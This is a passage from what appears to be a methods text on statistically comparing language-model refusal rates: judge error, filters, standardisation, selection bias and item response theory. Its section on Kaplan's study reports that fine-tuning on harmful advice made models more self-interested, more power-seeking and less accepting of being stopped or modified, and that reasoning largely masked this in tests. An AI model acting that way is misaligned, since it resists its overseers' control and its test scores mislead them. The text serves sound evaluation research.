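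p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For judge B's 51.8%, this gives (0.518 + 0.98 − 1)/0.83 = 60%, which is the correct rate. The correction depends on how well the labels estimate the judge's error rates. If people labelled 100 refusals and 100 other responses for judge B, the uncertainty in those estimates alone would give the corrected rate a standard error of about 2.7 points, which is too large to confirm a 5-point change. The labelled responses should also come from the version whose rate the evaluator is correcting, because of the problem with gentle refusals.

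This correction matters for a classifier in Kaplan's study that detects harmful medical advice. On answers whose status was already known, it labelled every correct answer safe but caught only 77% of the harmful ones. It flagged 54% of one model's answers as harmful. Dividing by 0.77 gives a corrected rate of about 70%, assuming the classifier misses the same share of that model's harmful answers.

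A judge can also change without the evaluator choosing a new one, because providers sometimes update a model without changing the name that programs use to request it. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through one such name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Anyone using ChatGPT-5 as a judge through that name would have faced the same risk.

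To catch this, the evaluator can keep a fixed set of responses with settled labels and have the judge score them again at every release. Some labels will change by chance. Kaplan's main classifier scored 600 replies twice and gave the same label 98.5% of the time, so about nine labels changed. Forty changes, mostly in one direction, would be strong evidence that the judge had shifted.

### Responses that fall between refusing and complying

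Sometimes the judge still works as well as before, but the categories no longer fit the responses. This happened when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had trained earlier models either to comply with a request or to refuse it outright, but it trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful response that stays within its safety rules, an approach it calls safe-completions. When asked about something with both innocent and dangerous uses, GPT-5 may explain the general principles and leave out the details that would make the answer dangerous.

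Suppose two versions each receive the same 100 requests, and a judge sorts the responses into three categories.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | 80 | 50 |
| Helps safely, leaving out the harmful part | 0 | 40 |
| Gives harmful help | 20 | 10 |

Harmful answers have halved, although the fall in the refusal rate from 80% to 50% looks like a serious loss of safety. A judge with only two labels, "refuse" and "comply", has to give the 40 safe answers one of them. If it counts them as compliance, compliance rises from 20% to 50%. If it counts them as refusals, the refusal rate rises from 80% to 90%. A small change in the judge's instructions could switch between these results, even with the same responses.

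OpenAI's not_unsafe metric, which passes any safe answer, avoids this problem but can't distinguish a version that helps safely from one that refuses every request. Reporting all three categories preserves that distinction, and the evaluator can rescore the old version's stored responses the same way.

Kaplan had to make a similar choice. On questions about whether a model would seek more resources or power for itself, only a clear "no" counted as aligned, so a hedged answer counted against the model just as a "yes" did. Some replies misunderstood the question and took no position, but the classifier still had to assign them to a category. When Kaplan set those replies aside, the main results held, but three results that had been barely significant no longer were.

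### Settings, servers and filters

Huang treats the model version, the settings of each request and the date the provider served it as parts of the system under test. The settings include the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. A developer who adds a line about caution to the system prompt between two tests may raise the refusal rate without any retraining. Huang used no system prompt, except for a one-line instruction that kept two Gemini models' answers readable by software, and disclosed the exception.

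Lowering the temperature can raise the overall refusal rate on one set of prompts and reduce it on another, because at a low temperature a model nearly always gives its most likely response. If a model refuses a prompt 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, it may refuse it almost every time near zero. If it refuses a prompt only 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, it may almost never refuse it near zero.

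A provider may change the software or hardware that runs even a pinned checkpoint, a copy of the model whose weights the developer has promised not to change. Kaplan ran the same unmodified model on several server instances and found that its score varied by up to about 3 points. The evidence that the servers caused this variation is weak, since these differences were among the three results that disappeared when Kaplan set aside replies that took no position. It is still safer to run both versions on the same servers at the same time. An evaluator comparing a new version with last year's figures can also rerun the old version today. If the old version's rate has moved by more than chance would explain, with the same prompts and judge, something in the conditions has changed.

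Providers' filters can have a far larger effect. In Jordan's study, a filter blocked 34.6% of the HarmBench prompts sent to Opus 5, and the refusal rate depends on how the evaluator counts the blocked prompts.

| What the evaluator counts | Opus 5 on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| Refusals written by the model, out of all prompts | 59.7% |
| Refusals written by the model, out of prompts the filter let through | 91% |
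| Refusals and blocks together, out of all prompts | 94% |

The last figure describes what a user encounters. The middle one comes closer to measuring the effect of training, though the blocked prompts are probably more extreme than the rest. The first figure is the least useful for comparing versions. If the provider removed the filter and Opus 5 refused the blocked prompts as often as the others, the rate of written refusals would rise from 60% to 91% even though the model had not changed.

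Evaluators can avoid this by recording blocks and refusals separately. They also need a rule for prompts that some providers block and others don't. Two of Huang's 20 dilemmas, both about veterinary cases, triggered refusals from only some providers, so Huang compared all the models on the other 18 and reported the two veterinary cases separately.

### Testing an unchanged model against itself

Some variation will remain however carefully an evaluator controls the conditions. Kaplan's October 2026 study measures it directly. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, which test whether a model declines resources or influence that its task doesn't require, and another 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A separate model rewrote each question in six ways, giving 180 probes on each topic. A third set was 35 harmful requests from HarmBench. The score on each set is the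 percentage of aligned answers, and drift is the change in that score, in percentage points.

Kaplan tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, along with many fine-tuned copies of them. As a null test, each of the 40 combinations of model and settings answered every probe twice. The true difference between the two runs is zero, so any observed difference is noise. On self-interest, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance alone.

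By repeating runs and rescoring replies, Kaplan could also measure how much of the noise came from each source. In the main self-interest comparisons, the classifier accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability and the models' own randomness for 73% to 96%. More questions would therefore improve precision much more than a more consistent judge would. This applies only to random error, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time adds no noise, and a null test can't reveal its bias.

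The smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is 2.8 standard errors. For Qwen with reasoning on, that was about 3 points on self-interest. For Llama, and for Qwen with reasoning off, it was between 6.5 and 11 points, because their answers varied more. On the 35 harmful requests, the smallest drift the test could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points, so a refusal test of that size would usually miss a 5-point change.

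Comparing rates of rare behaviours takes far larger tests. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. By the same arithmetic, distinguishing the 0.05% and 0.08% over-refusal rates that Anthropic published for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 would take more than 100,000 unpaired replies from each.

### Drift that appeared only with reasoning off

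To check that the test could detect a real change, Kaplan fine-tuned copies of a model, each on 6,000 medical questions and answers, a chosen share of which were subtly harmful. Kaplan trained the comparison model on correct answers to the same questions, to separate the effect of the harmful advice from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Kaplan tested Qwen with step-by-step reasoning turned on and off.

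| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest drift, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest drift, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from the comparison model, but the same weights scored 30 points lower with reasoning off. The readings with reasoning on came from different server instances, so they could be off by about 3 points, which is far too little to explain the gap. Llama, which has no reasoning phase, drifted by 19 points when trained on the same proportion of harmful advice.

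Measurements of Qwen's internal activity also changed steadily as the share of harmful advice in training increased. At 75% harmful advice, the power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%. These readings are hard to interpret on their own, because training on correct advice also moved the power-seeking reading without making the model's answers any more self-interested. That shift was about twice as large as the further shift from the harmful content.

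A little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate experiment on the 75% copy, allowing 256 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to 5. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with rows of dots or a repeated sentence, about 15 points of drift remained, compared with 23 when nothing came before the answer, though the evidence that this filler helps at all is weaker. Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, and that reasoning may also let the model's original safety training influence its answers again. Reasoning also pushed every copy towards the top of the scale, where differences are harder to see, but that could explain only part of a 30-point gap.

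The good scores with reasoning on are accurate for people who use the model that way. They would mislead an operator who switches reasoning off to save money, or a researcher who wants to know what the training changed. Scores also depend on how the evaluator treats unfinished reasoning. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, and found no detectable drift at 75%. When Kaplan cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the drift was about 4 points.

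Kaplan induced all this drift deliberately, in two small models, so it's unclear how often a developer's ordinary update would cause similar drift. But refusals changed even without harmful training data. With reasoning off, the Qwen copy trained only on correct medical advice refused harmful requests 31 percentage points less often than the original model. With reasoning on, the drop was 9 points, too small to distinguish from chance with only 35 prompts.

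## Adjusting for a changed mix of prompts

Once a developer has retired the older version, an evaluator may have only published results from two different sets of prompts. The evaluator can still compare them if both sets use the same categories of prompt and the results include a refusal rate for each category. The evaluator can then work out how much of the difference in the overall refusal rate comes from the mix of categories and how much from differences in refusal rates within them. Demographers developed this method to compare death rates, which depend on the mix of ages in a population much as refusal rates depend on the mix of prompts in a test.

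### Signs of a changed mix

The evaluator starts by listing each category's share of each prompt set. In the example with headline rates of 78% and 62%, plainly harmful prompts fell from 80% of the set to 40%. A shift like this affects the headline rate only if models refuse some categories more than others, which they nearly always do.

Version 2 has a higher refusal rate in both categories, yet its headline rate is 16 points lower. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds in every category reverses when the categories are combined.

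A changed mix can also distort a comparison without reversing it. If both versions were tested on the same mix, the overall difference would have to lie between the smallest and largest of the per-category differences, which here are 5 and 10 points. An overall rise of 20 points would therefore show that the mix had changed, just as the fall of 16 does.

US death rates show a reversal of this kind. Anderson and Rosenberg (1998), in *Age Standardization of Death Rates*, report that deaths per 100,000 people rose from 852 to 880 between 1979 and 1995. The population was ageing, and older people die at higher rates. The rate fell from 577 to 504 over the same period when the age distribution was held at that of 1940.

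Comparing categories is useful even when the mix of prompts has stayed the same, because an average can hide changes in individual categories. In a preliminary run covering seven aspects of alignment, Kaplan found clear shifts in self-interest and acceptance of oversight after fine-tuning, although the overall score did not change.

### Standardisation and decomposition

Direct standardisation applies both versions' category rates to one chosen mix. If s_c is the share of category c in that standard mix and r_c(v) is version v's refusal rate in the category, the standardised rate is

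R_s(v) = Σ s_c · r_c(v), summed over the categories c.

With a standard mix of half plainly harmful and half borderline prompts, version 1 has a rate of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%, and version 2 has a rate of 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%. The adjusted rate therefore rises by 7.5 points, although the unadjusted rate fell.

An evaluator may also want to explain the original 16-point fall. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula that splits a difference between two rates into a part due to composition and a part due to the rates within groups. If w_c is a category's share of a version's own item set, then

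R(2) − R(1) = Σ (average r_c) × (change in w_c) + Σ (average w_c) × (change in r_c).

Each average is over the two versions. The first sum is the effect of the prompt mix and the second is the effect of behaviour.

| | Change in share | Average refusal rate | Mix effect | Change in refusal rate | Average share | Behaviour effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | −40 points | 92.5% | −37 | +5 points | 60% | +3 |
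| Borderline | +40 points | 35% | +14 | +10 points | 40% | +4 |
| Total | | | −23 | | | +7 |

The new mix lowered the headline rate by 23 points and the new behaviour raised it by 7, for a net fall of 16. Only the total of the mix column is worth interpreting, because one category's share can't rise unless another's falls.

The evaluator could also calculate the two effects without taking averages. If the evaluator keeps the old mix and changes only the behaviour, the rate rises from 78% to 84%, so the behaviour effect is 6 points and the mix accounts for the remaining −22. With the new mix, the behaviour effect is 8 points and the mix effect is −24. The results differ because behaviour changed most in the category that grew. The first calculation counts this overlap in the mix effect, and the second counts it in the behaviour effect. Kitagawa's averages divide it equally between the two.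 *A new method to attribute differences in total deaths between groups* examined two methods that divide such overlaps unequally and found that their results changed depending on which population was used as the reference.

Kitagawa also described a three-part version that reports the overlap separately. In this example, it gives +6 for behaviour, −24 for the mix and +2 for the overlap. The equal split is easier to read, but the separate figure is useful when the overlap is large, because the size of the behaviour effect then depends heavily on the mix.

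The "behaviour" part covers everything that changed the rates within categories, such as a new judge or filter. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease*, which used Kitagawa's method to compare deaths among women and men, warns that the split is only arithmetic. A difference in death rates might come from how doctors fill in death certificates, and a difference in refusal rates might come from how the judge labels replies.

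### Choosing the standard mix

In the running example, the standard mix affects the size of the rise but not its direction, because both category rates went up. If one rate rises and the other falls, the choice of mix can decide which version appears stricter. Suppose instead that the new version refuses 95% of plainly harmful prompts, up from 90%, but only 20% of borderline ones, down from 30%. On a mix that is four-fifths plainly harmful, the overall refusal rate rises from 78% to 80%. On a mix that is two-fifths plainly harmful, it falls from 54% to 50%. The two versions have the same overall rate when plainly harmful prompts make up two-thirds of the mix.

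Developers often aim for this pattern. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at handling unsafe requests safely and at avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless ones. A single refusal rate for such a model could go up or down, and no one could tell from it whether the model had improved.

The same difficulty arises in international health statistics. In *Age Standardization of Rates*, Ahmad, Boschi-Pinto and colleagues (2001) calculated men's death rates from respiratory infections around 1995 using three standard populations. The table gives deaths per 100,000 for two of the countries.

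| Standard population | Singapore | Turkmenistan |
|---|---|---|
| Segi "world" standard (youngest) | 71.9 | 114.2 |
| World Health Organization standard | 93.3 | 91.2 |
| Scandinavian "European" standard (oldest) | 120.8 | 87.9 |

Turkmenistan's standardised death rate is far higher than Singapore's with the youngest standard population and far lower with the oldest. Which country has the higher rate depends on how much weight deaths at each age receive, so more data on either country would not settle it.

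Ahmad and colleagues concede that no standard is conceptually better than another. For the World Health Organization, they chose the world population's average projected age structure over the roughly 25 years they expected the standard to be used. This at least gives a reason for the weights that doesn't depend on the results. They also wanted the standard to stay fixed. England and Wales used to adopt a new one after every census, and statisticians had to recalculate all the historical rates each time.

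Evaluators of language models should likewise fix the standard mix before looking at the results, say what it represents, and publish the category rates so that readers can apply a different mix. The average of the two item mixes is reasonable for a single comparison, but a claim about what users experience should use weights from real traffic. Plainly harmful requests are probably a tiny fraction of that traffic, so a model's behaviour on them would barely affect the overall rate. It is usually clearer to report separate rates for harmful and legitimate requests, each standardised over its own topics.

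A standardised rate also means little by itself. For the same deaths in 1995, the US death rate was 504 per 100,000 with the 1940 population as the standard and 919 with the projected population of 2000. The trend depended less on the standard, with the rate falling 12.6% since 1979 under the first and 9.2% under the second. Standardised refusal rates are likewise meant for comparing versions, and the comparison is valid only if the rates use the same standard.

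OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes both a deliberately difficult test and an estimate for ordinary traffic. To make the estimate, OpenAI took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply, and labelled the new replies automatically. The forecast share of replies with disallowed sexual content rose from about 0.05% to 0.07%. On the difficult test, called Production Benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed slightly less often on sexual content than GPT-5.5 did (5.2% against 5.6%). Both findings are tentative, because the difference on the benchmark is tiny and OpenAI tested the forecasts at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories. But they don't necessarily conflict, just as OpenAI's two results on emotional reliance didn't.

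### Adjusting for several features at once

Besides topic, prompts vary in language, length and whether the request comes at the end of a long conversation. An evaluator could treat each combination as a category, but ten topics, five languages and two conversation lengths already make 100 combinations, and many would contain few prompts or none.

Regression reduces the number of quantities to estimate. For each version, the evaluator fits a regression that predicts refusal from the features, then uses it to estimate the version's chance of refusing each prompt in a standard set. The average of these estimates is the version's standardised refusal rate. Logistic regression is a common choice because it keeps every estimate between 0 and 1.

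For a linear regression, the difference between the two versions splits much as in Kitagawa's formula:

R(2) − R(1) = Σ (average b_k) × (change in x_k) + Σ (average x_k) × (change in b_k).

Here x_k is the average value of feature k in a version's item set and b_k is the feature's coefficient in that version's regression. The constant term counts as a feature that equals 1 for every prompt. Economists call this the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published it independently in 1973 in work on wage gaps. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that it gives the same results as Kitagawa's method when the outcome is yes or no, the predictors are indicators for mutually exclusive categories, and the regression is ordinary linear regression. Kitagawa's method needs only the published shares and rates, whereas a regression on several features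 normally needs the result for each prompt.

A strong predictor of refusal doesn't necessarily explain a difference between headline rates. A model may refuse far more often in one language than in another, but if that language makes up 10% of both prompt sets, it contributes nothing to the mix effect. The Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* makes the same point about race and poverty.

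The simplest regressions also assume that the effects of features add up. Suppose the old version refused 20% of short fraud prompts, 60% of short weapons prompts and 80% of long weapons conversations, and the old set had no long fraud conversations. The regression would add the 20-point difference between short and long weapons prompts to the 20% for short fraud prompts, and predict that the old version would refuse 40% of long fraud conversations. If the true rate was 20%, and long fraud conversations make up a quarter of the standard mix, the old version's standardised rate would be 5 points too high. An unchanged new version would then seem to have become less strict.

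Weighting adjusts for the changed mix without having to model refusals. Each prompt's weight is its category's share of the standard mix divided by that category's share of the item set. To bring version 1's set to the 50/50 mix, each plainly harmful prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each borderline one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With a single set of categories, this gives exactly the same rate as direct standardisation. When there are many features, the evaluator can train a classifier to tell which of the two sets a prompt came from and derive the weights from its predicted odds. If the classifier is almost always right, the sets have too little in common for any weighting to make them comparable.

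Giving a few prompts large weights wastes data, because those prompts then determine most of the result. The effective sample size, (Σ weight)²/Σ weight², is a common measure of this loss. If version 1's set has 320 plainly harmful prompts and 80 borderline ones, weighting it to a 50/50 mix reduces the effective size from 400 to 256. Weighting it to a mix with only 5% plainly harmful prompts reduces it to about 89.

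### When the adjustment fails

Each category has to mean the same thing in both sets of prompts. The safest way to ensure this is to have the same people or the same classifier label all the prompts together, without seeing any responses. Matching names are not enough, because a category's meaning can change while its name stays the same, as "hate" did when OpenAI merged "harassment" into it. If a category occurs in only one set, the evaluator has to either guess the missing rate or leave the category out of the comparison and say so.

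Each category also needs enough prompts. The standard error of a standardised rate is

SE = √(Σ s_c² · r_c(1 − r_c)/n_c),

where n_c is the number of prompts in category c. With 400 prompts for each version, divided according to the original mixes, the 7.5-point rise on the 50/50 mix has a standard error of about 3.2 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 14. If version 1's set had contained only 10 borderline prompts, those alone would have contributed 7 points to the standard error.

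The assumption most likely to fail is that prompts within a category are equally difficult in both sets, so that the same model would refuse the same share of each. Jordan's rewritten prompts kept the topic but drew almost no refusals, which suggests this assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose half of the prompts in each category of the old set ask for working instructions and the rest ask for explanations, while three-quarters of those in the new set ask for instructions. The table shows the results for one unchanged model.

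| | Refuses, explanations | Refuses, instructions | Rate on old set | Rate on new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 80% | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| Borderline | 10% | 50% | 30% | 40% |

The last two columns are the same as the rates of versions 1 and 2 in the running example, so an unchanged model could produce the whole behaviour effect of +7 points. Standardisation would still remove the 23 points due to the mix of categories, but the change in difficulty within categories would remain and be counted as a change in behaviour.

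If evaluators know which prompts ask for instructions, they can solve the problem by splitting each category in two. But the prompts may still differ in some way that nobody recorded, and finer categories contain fewer prompts. It helps to state how large an unrecorded difference would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Here, it would be enough if the prompts in each category were on average 7 points more likely to draw a refusal. Methods that estimate the difficulty of each prompt can relax the assumption if the two sets share some prompts or if some models were tested on both.

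### Had GPT-4 got worse?

A well-known dispute from 2023 concerned a test that lacked one category of question. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same 500 questions, each asking whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Confino (2023) reported the result in Fortune under a headline about GPT-4's fall, *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering…*. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had deteriorated, and the paper seemed to confirm this.

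Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers from the same range, 1,000 to 20,000. Each was a product of two primes above 30, so that a model couldn't use a shortcut such as checking the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called a number prime, and the June version almost always called it composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. All four versions usually answered without checking for divisors, even when they listed divisors to check.

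The share of primes in the test therefore determined the result. If a model that always answers "prime" is replaced by one that always answers "composite", measured accuracy falls from 100% to 0% on a set of primes, stays at 50% on an even mix, and rises from 0% to 100% on a set of composites.

The comparison was paired, so the change in answers was real. The mistake was to treat accuracy on primes as a measure of how well a model can tell primes from composites. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the paper contained no evidence that the model had become less capable. They added that such a change can still break products built on the model.

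Chen and colleagues published a revised version of the paper in the Harvard Data Science Review as *How is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2024). On a set with equal numbers of primes and composites, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. This 33-point drop is about a third of the drop they first reported. In October 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor still argued that there was no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, only that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit it.

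The two teams' composites may also have differed in difficulty. If the March version still got about 98% of the primes right, 84% overall implies that it got about 70% of the composites right, which is hard to square with the finding that it called almost every number prime. The likely reason is that the revised set included easier composites. One of its examples is 4323, which is divisible by 3, while Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded all numbers with small factors. An even mix of primes and composites was fairer than primes alone, but the score still depended on which composites were used.

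Chen and colleagues also tested refusals with 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, which they took as a sign of stronger safety measures. Like the primes, these questions all had the same correct response, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The revised paper added 1,506 questions from public opinion surveys, and the share on which GPT-4 gave an opinion fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. Whether a chatbot should give opinions is debatable, but together the two results suggest GPT-4 had become more reluctant in general, which the sensitive questions alone could not show.

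### Prompts chosen because an earlier version failed them

Evaluators often test a new model on prompts that the previous version handled badly. This is a sensible way to check whether the developer has fixed known problems, but it doesn't reliably show which version is safer.

Suppose two versions are equally safe. Each always fails the same 200 of 1,000 candidate prompts, and the two sets of failures are independent, so they overlap on about 40 prompts. If an evaluator builds a test from the first version's 200 failures, the first version fails all of them and the second fails about 40, or 20%. The second version appears to have cut failures by 80 percentage points, although it fails just as many of the candidate prompts. A test built from the second version's failures would make the first version look safer by the same amount.

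Regression to the mean is a separate problem, which arises when failures happen by chance. Suppose each version has a 20% chance of failing any prompt on any try. The evaluator again collects the prompts that the first version failed once. If both versions then try these prompts, each fails about 20% of them. The successor appears to improve only because the evaluator compares its new responses with the old ones used to select the prompts.

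In practice, a model usually fails some prompts every time and others only some of the time. In the last row of the table, each version always fails a tenth of the prompts and has a one-in-nine chance of failing each of the others, so its overall failure rate is still 20%.

| Why the first version failed | First version, original responses | First version, run again | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
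| Always fails these prompts | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Chance | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Half of each | 100% | 56% | 20% |

Running the first version again removes the effect of chance, which accounts for 44 points in the last row. The other 36 points remain no matter how often the evaluator repeats the test, because the prompts still target the first version's particular weaknesses. Successive versions probably share many failures, which would make this bias smaller in practice than in the example.

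OpenAI does not specify which models' failures went into its Production Benchmarks, or whether it has since added failures from newer models. Comparisons are fairer between models that all came after the set was built. The bias also matters less when the newer model scores worse. In the July 2026 card, the share of acceptable responses on gore is 0.800 for GPT-5.5 and 0.708 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Selecting on older models' failures should have favoured GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't explain the decline. Chance might explain it, since the scores are consistent with a test of 65 conversations in which GPT-5.5 gave 52 acceptable responses and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 46.

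This kind of selection can change how models rank on language-understanding tests. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen, Huang and Bowman (2021) used each of 18 models to filter out easy items. The filtered sets were harder, but the ranking of the tested models depended heavily on which model was used as the filter. Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed. A similar filter for refusals might well favour borderline prompts whose correct response is disputed.

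One remedy is to treat both versions alike by building the test set from prompts that at least one of them fails. The example with fixed failures has 360 such prompts. Each version fails 200 of them, or 56%, so the test is difficult and still shows the versions to be equally safe. The evaluator needs access to both versions when building the set and has to run both again before comparing them.

If the newer version doesn't exist yet, the evaluator can select prompts with a panel of other models, for example by keeping those that at least two out of six fail, so that no single model's peculiarities determine the set. The panel should not resemble one version more than the other, so it shouldn't consist of the developer's older models. OpenAI's test for gender bias uses about 600 prompts from scenarios in which GPT-4o-mini often gave biased responses. GPT-4o-mini isn't among the models compared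 in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, so the prompts weren't selected for the failures of a model in the comparison, though some of the newer models may share more of its weaknesses than others.

An evaluator can also keep some of the prompts that the first version passed. Suppose the set contains all 200 of the first version's failures and a random tenth of its 800 passes, and each of those 80 passes gets a weight of 10. The first version's weighted failure rate is 200/1,000 = 20%. The second version fails 40 of the 200 and about 16 of the 80, so its weighted failure rate is (40 + 160)/1,000 = 20%. Both rates are correct, and the set still contains every known failure. If the evaluator had kept only the failures, no weighting could have produced the correct rates, because the set would contain no prompts that the first version passed.

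Writing new prompts is a further safeguard. After the preliminary run showed the clearest drift on self-interest and oversight, Kaplan wrote new questions on both and reported results only from those. An evaluator can likewise write new prompts on the topics of known failures. OpenAI's tests for factual errors allow a similar check, because one set contains conversations that users had flagged for errors by earlier models and another contains conversations representative of fact-heavy use. GPT-5.5 Instant made fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant on both. The improvement on the representative set is better evidence of a general gain, because OpenAI did not choose those conversations for past mistakes.

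## Scoring refusal as a latent trait

Reweighting categories can't correct for a change in difficulty within a category. Item response theory (IRT), the statistical method behind many standardised exams, instead estimates a location for each prompt. An evaluator can then compare two versions that answered entirely different prompts, provided all the prompts' locations are on one scale.

### The Rasch and two-parameter models

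IRT assumes that a version's responses depend on one hidden quantity, θ, here its strictness about refusing. Each item has a location b on the same scale, the value of θ at which a version refuses the item half the time. A request for a working bomb design has a low b, because even a lax version will usually refuse it. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program has a high b, because only a very strict version would refuse it.

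The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest IRT model in 1960:

P(refusal) = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A version refuses an item 50% of the time when θ equals b, 73% when θ is one unit above b, and 88% when θ is two units above b.

Under this model, the log odds of refusal are θ − b. When two versions face the same item, b cancels out, so the gap between their log odds is the difference between their θs and is the same on every item. *Models*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, treats this cancellation as the basis for comparing test-takers who answered different questions.

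In the running example, refusals rise from 90% to 95% on plainly harmful prompts and from 30% to 40% on borderline ones. The odds of refusal more than double on the harmful prompts (from 9 to 19) but rise by only about half on the borderline ones (from 0.43 to 0.67), although the borderline rise is larger in percentage points. In log odds, the rises are 0.75 and 0.44. If each category were a single item, the Rasch model could not fit these figures, because it requires equal rises in log odds.

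The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, allows for this by giving each item a discrimination a:

P(refusal) = σ(a(θ − b)).

The gap in log odds between two versions is now a times the difference in θ, so the example fits if a is about 1.7 times as large for the plainly harmful item as for the borderline one. A version one unit above an item's location refuses it 88% of the time if a is 2, but 62% if a is 0.5. An item's a may be low because its wording is ambiguous, the judge scores it erratically, or models refuse it for reasons largely unrelated to strictness.

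If every a is positive, a stricter version is more likely to refuse each item. So neither latent-trait model can describe an update that makes a version refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, which is what OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator who fitted a single θ to such a version might find no change.

Psychometricians disagree about which model to prefer. Stanford AIMS Lab describes one school that accepts only the Rasch model and discards items that don't fit it, because under the 2PL a unit of θ has a different effect on each item. The other school says this loses real information about which items discriminate well. Under the Rasch model, the number of refusals captures all the information the responses hold about θ, so if all versions answer the same items, ranking them by θ or by refusal rate gives the same order. Under the 2PL, each refusal counts in proportion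 to its item's discrimination, so an evaluator also needs to record which items each version refused.

### Estimating a version's strictness

Suppose the evaluator already knows each item's a and b. Let x_i be 1 if the version refused item i and 0 if it didn't, and let p_i(θ) be the probability of refusal from the formula. The likelihood of the whole set of responses is

L(θ) = Π p_i(θ)^(x_i) · (1 − p_i(θ))^(1 − x_i), multiplied over the items i.

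The usual estimate is the θ that maximises the likelihood. For example, take three items at 0, 1 and 2, all with a = 1, and a version that refuses only the first. The likelihood is 0.23 at θ = −1, 0.33 at θ = 0.2 and 0.12 at θ = 2. The maximum is at about θ = 0.2, though three responses are too few for a precise estimate.

At the maximum, the observed refusals, weighted by discrimination, equal the expected ones:

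Σ a_i · x_i = Σ a_i · p_i(θ).

When every a is 1, the evaluator only has to find the θ at which the expected refusal rate matches the observed rate. The table gives the expected rates for two values of θ.

| Item location | Refusal rate at θ = 0 | Refusal rate at θ = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 93% |
| −1 | 73% | 82% |
| 0 | 50% | 63% |
| 1 | 27% | 38% |
| 2 | 12% | 19% |
| Average of −2, −1 and 0 | 70% | 79% |
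| Average of 0, 1 and 2 | 30% | 40% |

Suppose an evaluator tests an old version on equal numbers of prompts at −2, −1 and 0, and it refuses 70% of them. A year later, the evaluator tests a new version on fresh prompts at 0, 1 and 2, and it refuses 40%. The old version has a θ of 0 and the new one about 0.5, so the new version is stricter even though its refusal rate is 30 points lower. The old version would refuse only 30% of the fresh prompts. If every prompt in both sets were labelled "borderline", standardising by category would not show that the new version is stricter.

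The precision of the estimate depends on the Fisher information, which for the 2PL is

I(θ) = Σ a_i² · p_i(θ) · (1 − p_i(θ)).

The standard error of θ is 1/√I(θ). *CalibratedRubric* (2026) uses this formula to work out how many judgements an evaluation needs. With 300 prompts in each set, the standard error is about 0.13 for each version, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. With 30 prompts in each set, the interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.7, so the evaluator could not tell which version was stricter.

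A prompt gives the most information about versions whose θ is close to its location. If a is 1, it takes about 14 prompts located four units from a version's θ to give as much information as one located exactly at it. A prompt with a = 2 gives 16 times as much information at its own location as a prompt with a = 0.5 gives at its own. Three units away, it gives only about a quarter as much as the a = 0.5 prompt does at the same distance, because nearly all versions that far away respond to it in the same way. A set of prompts with high a should therefore have locations spread across the range of versions that the evaluator expects to test.

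### What the comparison depends on

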